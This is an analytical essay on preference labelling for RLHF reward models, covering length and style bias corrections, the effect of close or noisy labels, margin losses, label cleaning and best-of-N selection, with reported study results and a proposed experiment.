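Judging quality includes some attention to wording. A clear answer is easier to use, and a kind tone can matter a great deal to someone who is upset. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that longer answers often explain things better and that users sometimes ask for them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) calls it an oversimplification to explain human preferences by length alone. Because people differ in how much detail they want, no single correction for length will suit everyone.

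Better guidance can direct labellers towards substance. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", which they think partly explains why their models became more honest. Guidance can also help a trained reward model. When Sharma and colleagues put a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, the Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic answers.

A rule about style can replace one bias with another. If all labellers follow NVIDIA's rule to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, the reward model could learn to penalise useful extra steps.

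Statistical control for style leaves the labels alone and estimates the effect of style separately. A simple version for length is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(q_1 - q_2 + \gamma(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big),$$

where $q$ is quality, $\ell$ is length in words and $\gamma$ is the value of one extra word. A team fits all of these to the labels and then uses only $q$. Chatbot Arena's style control uses length and Markdown formatting. In a small comparison of reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues found that those with higher accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs produced chatbots that lost less when the evaluation controlled for these features.

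Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.025, which matches the 55% preference for eight extra words. If an answer with 80 extra words wins 90% of the time, the total gap is 2.20. The control attributes 2.00 of that to length and leaves 0.20 for quality. This split is right if the extra words are padding, but if they explain how to avoid food poisoning, the control has removed most of their value. The control can also correct only for features that a program can measure, such as the paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). It would not detect a misleadingly confident tone unless someone found a way to measure it.

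Teams can also balance the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. When Singhal and colleagues did this with the WebGPT labels, reward no longer correlated with length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. Balancing had removed data and whatever real information length carried. Balancing worked better on the technical questions, where AI judges preferred the new chatbot's answers 57% of the time, even though they were over 100 tokens shorter on average.

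*Patterning in Practice* gives the clearest case of a correction going wrong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected accuracy on RM-Bench, gave more weight to pairs that reduced the model's reliance on style, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that only sounded alarming.

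Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. The correction was meant for wording, but it changed what the reward model learned about stance because it treated these pairs as examples of length bias. It cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and reversed the label on 27% of them, so the reward model learned that the refusal was better. When the researchers restored these pairs to their normal weight, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard pairs remained.

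A finer version of the method set separate targets for each type of prompt and almost eliminated the fall on harmless requests. It gained less than the first version on hard pairs (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points, compared with 1.4).

*BiasReducer* avoids retraining by editing only the output layer. It finds the direction in the network's internal state that varies with a feature such as length or confidence, and makes the score depend less on it. Across the five reward models, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 8.3 points on average, and on the Chatbot Arena votes by 18.0. The edit also weakens the influence of anything else that varies along that direction, including the useful detail that often comes with length. To limit this, Liu and colleagues allowed only edits that kept the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a fixed limit.

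Wording-only pairs could be part of the solution. *Patterning in Practice* describes a proof by other researchers that, in a simplified model, adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features makes a reward model rely less on those features, without making it worse at learning the relevant ones. The egg pair would be useful if it were labeled "equal", but forcing a choice between its two answers could teach the bias. Someone would still have to decide which pairs are equal, and wrongly labeling a pair "equal" could teach the reward model that "probably" makes no difference.

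## Whether unreliable close choices harm the trained model

Forcing labellers to choose between two equally good answers can teach a reward model a preference that nobody holds. Experimental results differ on how much harm this does, partly because researchers define a close pair differently.

### Training on pairs that split labellers

In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation team tried leaving out unreliable labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels below each person's confidence threshold were less useful than the rest, but still worth including. Leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The team gave no figures for these tests. Because dropping labels also left less data, the tests show only that low-confidence labels are worth keeping once a team has paid for them, not whether the money would have been better spent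 on other pairs.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used comparisons from the same OpenAI project that more than one person had labelled. Agreement ranged from an 11 to 11 split among 22 labellers on one pair to all 22 choosing the same summary on another. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of the same size, 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample.

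They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means that the reward model and the experts ranked the summaries identically, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

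| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the high-agreement pairs worked best for factual consistency, and training on the spread worked best for coherence and relevance. This would make sense if clear choices mostly depend on obvious faults and closer ones on finer qualities. But much of the variation probably comes from which 2,000 pairs ended up in each set. Gooding and Mansoor say that the random set had much the same mix of agreement as the spread, yet the models trained on these two sets scored 0.69 and 0.35 respectively on factual consistency.

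A small summariser trained with the reward models again did best with the spread and worst with the low-agreement set. The measure was ROUGE, which counts how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written one, so it is a rough guide to quality. Close choices seem to teach little on their own, but a reward model can learn from a mixture that includes them.

### Giving clear choices more influence

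Meta tested its margin loss on the helpfulness data for Llama 2. This loss trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between two answers' scores when the labeller's preference is stronger. The table shows how often the reward model picked the same answer as the labeller.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
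| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Compared with no margin, the large margin raised accuracy on the most distinct pairs by 1.6 points and lowered it on the closest pairs by 0.2 points. The small margin improved accuracy at every level of distinctness, and on the closest pairs it was 0.7 points better than the large margin. These results are therefore weak evidence that emphasising clear choices makes a reward model worse at close ones. Meta also found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

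Other tests of margins found similarly small gains. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 label preference strength in Anthropic's 2022 data. Adding these margins raised a reward model's accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%.

Khorasani and colleagues used human labels of preference strength from HelpSteer3 in direct preference optimisation, and a reward model judged the results on 800 prompts. A one-billion-parameter model trained with fixed margins beat one trained without them 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. With eight billion parameters, the model trained with margins won 54.8% of the time (95% interval 51.4% to 58.2%).

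Their best version, which also corrected for answer length and learned a scale for each prompt, had a win rate of 65.3%. The scale softened the loss on prompts where earlier models had fallen short of the labelled margins. Without the scale, the win rate was 56.6%, so adjusting for the prompt seems to have helped more than the strength labels alone. But the researchers warn that the scale may reflect the earlier models' errors as well as uncertainty among labellers.

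### Correcting errors with other reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's data with the scores of eight public reward models. All eight models disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 18.7%. The researchers conclude that more than 25% of the data is of doubtful quality.

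Many of these pairs were not close choices. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The answer labelled as better suggested asking the dog, and the other suggested a bed and some toys. All eight reward models scored the second answer higher, and most people would probably prefer it too.

Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, with options for "both are good" and "both are bad". They then examined the pairs on which all eight reward models and a majority of the new labellers rejected the original label, and attributed 64% of these to plain mistakes. Where the new labellers disagreed with each other, the most common cause (37%) was that they differed on how serious a fault was.

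Based on these results, the researchers flipped a label if no reward model agreed with it. In the harmlessness data, they removed pairs if only one to three models agreed with the label, since both answers were often bad. They kept helpfulness pairs with equally low agreement, because those disagreements often came from taste, and they kept all the remaining pairs. Their published percentages imply that they flipped about 7% of the dataset and removed about 8%.

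They then trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation on the original and the cleaned data. GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. Ten other cleaning methods and variants scored lower, including removing or flipping the 10% of pairs with the smallest average reward gap.

The 77% win-or-tie rate is less impressive than it seems, because two identical models would tie every time and score 100%. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but the models were tested on different sets, and the cleaned set may have been easier. Still, the comparison suggests a team may gain more from correcting clear mistakes than from removing close choices.

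In a related, larger experiment, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. With about 290,000 checked pairs, an eight-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The unchecked pairs wasted computing power but apparently did little harm, though they could have been bad for many reasons besides being close choices.

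### Imitating the better answer in a close pair

Close pairs may be useful in one kind of training and harmful in another. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by language models. They called a pair difficult if its two ratings were close. When they trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the results got worse as the ratings got closer.

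A possible reason is that direct preference optimisation can make both answers in a pair less likely, including the preferred one. This happens more easily when the two answers are similar. The researchers therefore used the method only on the easier pairs, starting with the largest rating gaps. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they trained the model to imitate only the higher-rated answer.

On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate after controlling for length rose from 9.4% with ordinary training to 14.4% when the model was trained to imitate the preferred answers in the closest pairs. Discarding those pairs gave a smaller win rate than imitation did. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, imitation lowered the win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%.

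These results show that the text in close pairs can be useful, but not that the preference labels are. The two answers in each pair had almost the same rating, so imitating the lower-rated one might have worked equally well. Testing this would show whether the labels mattered. The results also depended heavily on how many pairs were classed as difficult. When the researchers treated about half of all pairs as difficult instead of about a tenth, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

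### Flipping labels at random

Researchers can study label errors more directly by adding them. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), several times each and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The smaller model's average reward gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table shows the smaller model's results.

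| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Choices that differ from the clean model's | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

Wu argues that accuracy hides the damage. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If a share $p$ of people prefer an answer and a fraction $s$ of labels are flipped at random, the share of labels favouring it becomes

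$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p.$$

With 16.3% of labels flipped, the threat pair's fitted gap falls from 2.94 to 1.41, and the egg pair's falls from 0.20 to about 0.13. The same answer stays ahead in each pair as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with enough data, a reward model would still rank the answers correctly.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful either. Halving every score doesn't change which of several answers scores highest, and a team can offset the smaller scores in reinforcement learning by halving the penalty $\beta$. The larger model's halving point is uncertain, because it comes from a fitted curve and Wu tested nothing between 30% and 50%.

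The accuracy figures may still understate the damage, because the test labels contain errors too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were already noisy. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a measured loss of 4.5 points means a true loss of about 6.4 points.

The correlation between reward and length nearly doubled as label errors rose to 30%. This fits the idea that reward models rely on length when the labels contain little other information. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50% errors, but that is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. At 50% the labels contain no information about length, so any remaining correlation probably comes from the network itself.

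*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found larger drops in accuracy in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. Replacing half the labels with random ones cut accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. If random labels favour each answer equally often, this is like flipping a quarter of all the labels. The model went through the data five times, which gave it more opportunity to memorise errors. RewardBench also has more reliable answers than Anthropic's test set.

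In the same experiments, systematic errors in how strongly labellers rated their preferences did little harm. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. This is reassuring for teams whose labellers use "slightly better" in different ways, but the experiments didn't test a shared preference for longer answers, which is also a systematic error.

### Best-of-N selection

Wu also tested whether the corrupted reward models chose worse answers. In best-of-$N$ selection, a chatbot writes $N$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. With $N = 1$ the reward model has no influence, and its influence grows with $N$.

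For each of 200 prompts, Wu sampled 64 answers from a small Google model and used each reward model to select from up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the selected answers. Its own selections scored 0.335 higher than a random answer, while those of the model trained with 50% flipped labels scored no higher than a random answer.

The result at 50% is expected, since labels flipped half the time are pure noise. The comparison with the clean model is less fair because that model is also the judge, so it would score higher by its own standard even if people saw no improvement. Human judges would better test the lower error rates, which are closer to what a team might face.

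Every corrupted model's own scores rose as $N$ increased, which Wu describes as an illusion of improvement. This would happen with any scoring method. Even if scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 8 is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. A team therefore can't tell from rising scores whether its reward model works.

Best-of-N is also a mild form of optimisation. On the scale of the KL penalty, it moves the chatbot at most about $\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$ from its starting point, or 3.2 for $N = 64$. Reinforcement learning moved OpenAI's final summarisation models from 2020 by 14 to 18, so a flaw that does little harm in best-of-64 could do more under reinforcement learning.

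*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the two methods also differ in how well test accuracy predicts the resulting chatbot's quality. With a fixed number of comparisons, testing more answers per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, up to a point, but did not significantly improve its prediction of reinforcement learning results.

### Flipping the closest 30%

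The part of Wu's experiment most relevant to close choices flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly eliminated the average reward gap in both models, while flipping the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, flipping the smallest-margin pairs changed 40% of choices on the test set, compared with 23% for the largest-margin pairs and 20% for a random 30%.

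The loss suggests that errors on clear choices are more harmful than errors on close ones, whereas this claim implies that errors on close choices are much more harmful. Once a reward model has fitted both pairs, the loss for a flipped label has a slope of 0.95 on the threat pair and 0.55 on the egg pair, so a flipped label pushes the model harder on the threat pair. Flipping every label also changes the egg pair only a little, from a 55–45 split to 45–55, while it changes the threat pair from 95–5 to 5–95.

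Suppose a dataset has 30% clear pairs on which 95% of people agree, 40% on which 75% agree, and 30% close pairs on which 55% agree.

| Labels flipped | Share of labels that favour the more popular answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| A random 30% | 60% |
| The closest 30% | 72% |
| The clearest 30% | 48% |

Flipping the labels of the closest pairs should therefore do the least damage, and flipping those of the clearest pairs the most. Wu found the reverse, so it matters how closeness was measured. Wu defines the groups only as the lowest-margin and highest-margin pairs and doesn't say which scores the margins came from.

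The margin could be the clean reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The pairs with the lowest margins would then mostly be ones where the model scored the rejected answer higher, as it did on about a third of the test set. Flipping those labels would make them match the model's scores, which should strengthen the signal. If the margin was instead the absolute difference between the scores, the closest pairs would be those whose two answers the model scored almost equally. Flipping those labels should do little unless people agreed on these pairs and the model hadn't yet learned why.

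That last case could explain Wu's result, since flipping reliable labels would create consistent errors on what the model still had to learn. A sorting mistake that swapped the two groups of pairs could also explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stated measure of closeness, Wu's result is poor evidence that errors on the egg pair are worse than errors on the threat pair.

Flipping all the labels in a group isn't a realistic model of labelling errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement tends to be higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this with labellers who choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and $\beta$ here measures the labeller's skill. With $\beta =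 1$, these labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

With 40,000 simulated labels, Bradley–Terry reward models beat models trained as ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. They lost this advantage as errors increased, so the best training method may depend on how many close choices a dataset contains.

### Close for people or close for a model

A small gap between two model scores doesn't always mean that people found the choice difficult, though many of these studies treat it as if it did.

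| | People agree | People split or see no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model gives a large gap | It has learned the preference, or is confidently wrong | It may be relying on something irrelevant, such as length |
| The reward model gives a small gap | A label can teach it something new | The scores are about right |

A pair with a correct answer and a subtly false one could be in the bottom left cell, and the egg pair could be in the top right. Zhang and colleagues' work on diverging preferences suggests such mismatches are common, since ordinary reward models gave similar reward gaps to pairs on which labellers agreed and pairs on which they strongly disagreed. Dropping pairs with small reward gaps would therefore remove some of the most useful labels and keep some of the worst.

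This helps explain why studies of pair selection seem to contradict each other. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, with a fixed number of labels, labelling pairs with small predicted gaps worked better. But the labels came from an AI stand-in for people, which could have a firm preference where the model in training had none. The result supports collecting labels where the model is unsure, but it doesn't show that labels are useful where people are unsure.

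*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compared ways of choosing 40% of a dataset, or about 24,000 pairs, to train Llama and Gemma chatbots. One method favoured pairs with a large gap between the two responses according to a separate reward model, and another favoured pairs with a small gap according to the chatbot's own probabilities. A measure combining the two did best on every benchmark, ahead of either one alone and of random selection. The most useful pairs seem to be those that a good reward model separates clearly but the chatbot does not yet.

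Ratings from language models can also be wrong. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. An error like this would give many pairs the wrong label and put them in the wrong difficulty group.

### An experiment at equal labelling cost

None of these studies compares different ways of using the same amount of human labelling time. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* counts every label as equally expensive, but labelling a single pair for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took from ten seconds to five minutes.

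Suppose a team has 500 hours of labelling time and half its pairs are close. A clear choice takes one minute, a forced close choice takes two, and pressing an "equal" button takes 30 seconds. The team could compare five approaches.

| Approach | Labels on clear choices | Labels on close choices |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice and keep everything | 10,000 | 10,000 choices |
| Force a choice and drop the close ones | 10,000 | None |
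| Force a choice and grade the close ones | 10,000 | 10,000 grades |
| Allow "equal" and drop those pairs | 20,000 | None |
| Allow "equal" and keep those pairs | 20,000 | 20,000 ties |

The times are assumptions, so the team would have to measure them. Under these assumptions, an "equal" button would get the team twice as many clear labels for the same money. Dropping close choices after paying for them misses this gain, so it is a poor test of whether to collect them.

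To test the reward models, the team would need a separate set of pairs, each labeled by at least ten new people, some of whom would judge the same pairs again a week later. The set should include pairs that differ in stance, pairs with factual errors, and pairs that differ only in wording. A good reward model would score the popular answer higher on clear pairs and give similar scores to both answers where people saw no difference. Pairs on which people had firm but opposite preferences should be grouped separately, since similar scores there hide a real disagreement.

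The team would then use each reward model for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, repeat the training several times, and ask people to compare the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which. Reliably detecting a 53% win rate would take about 2,200 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, as in Yeh and colleagues' test, a team could reliably detect only win rates of about 64% or more.

If dropping the forced close choices improved the chatbot, those labels would be harming it. If keeping the ties worked better than dropping them, close pairs would be useful for teaching that two answers are equally good. The team could also repeat Wu's test by flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that divided people most and, separately, on the 30% with the smallest reward gaps. If only the second change did serious harm, Wu's result would probably come from choices that are clear to people but hard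 for the model.
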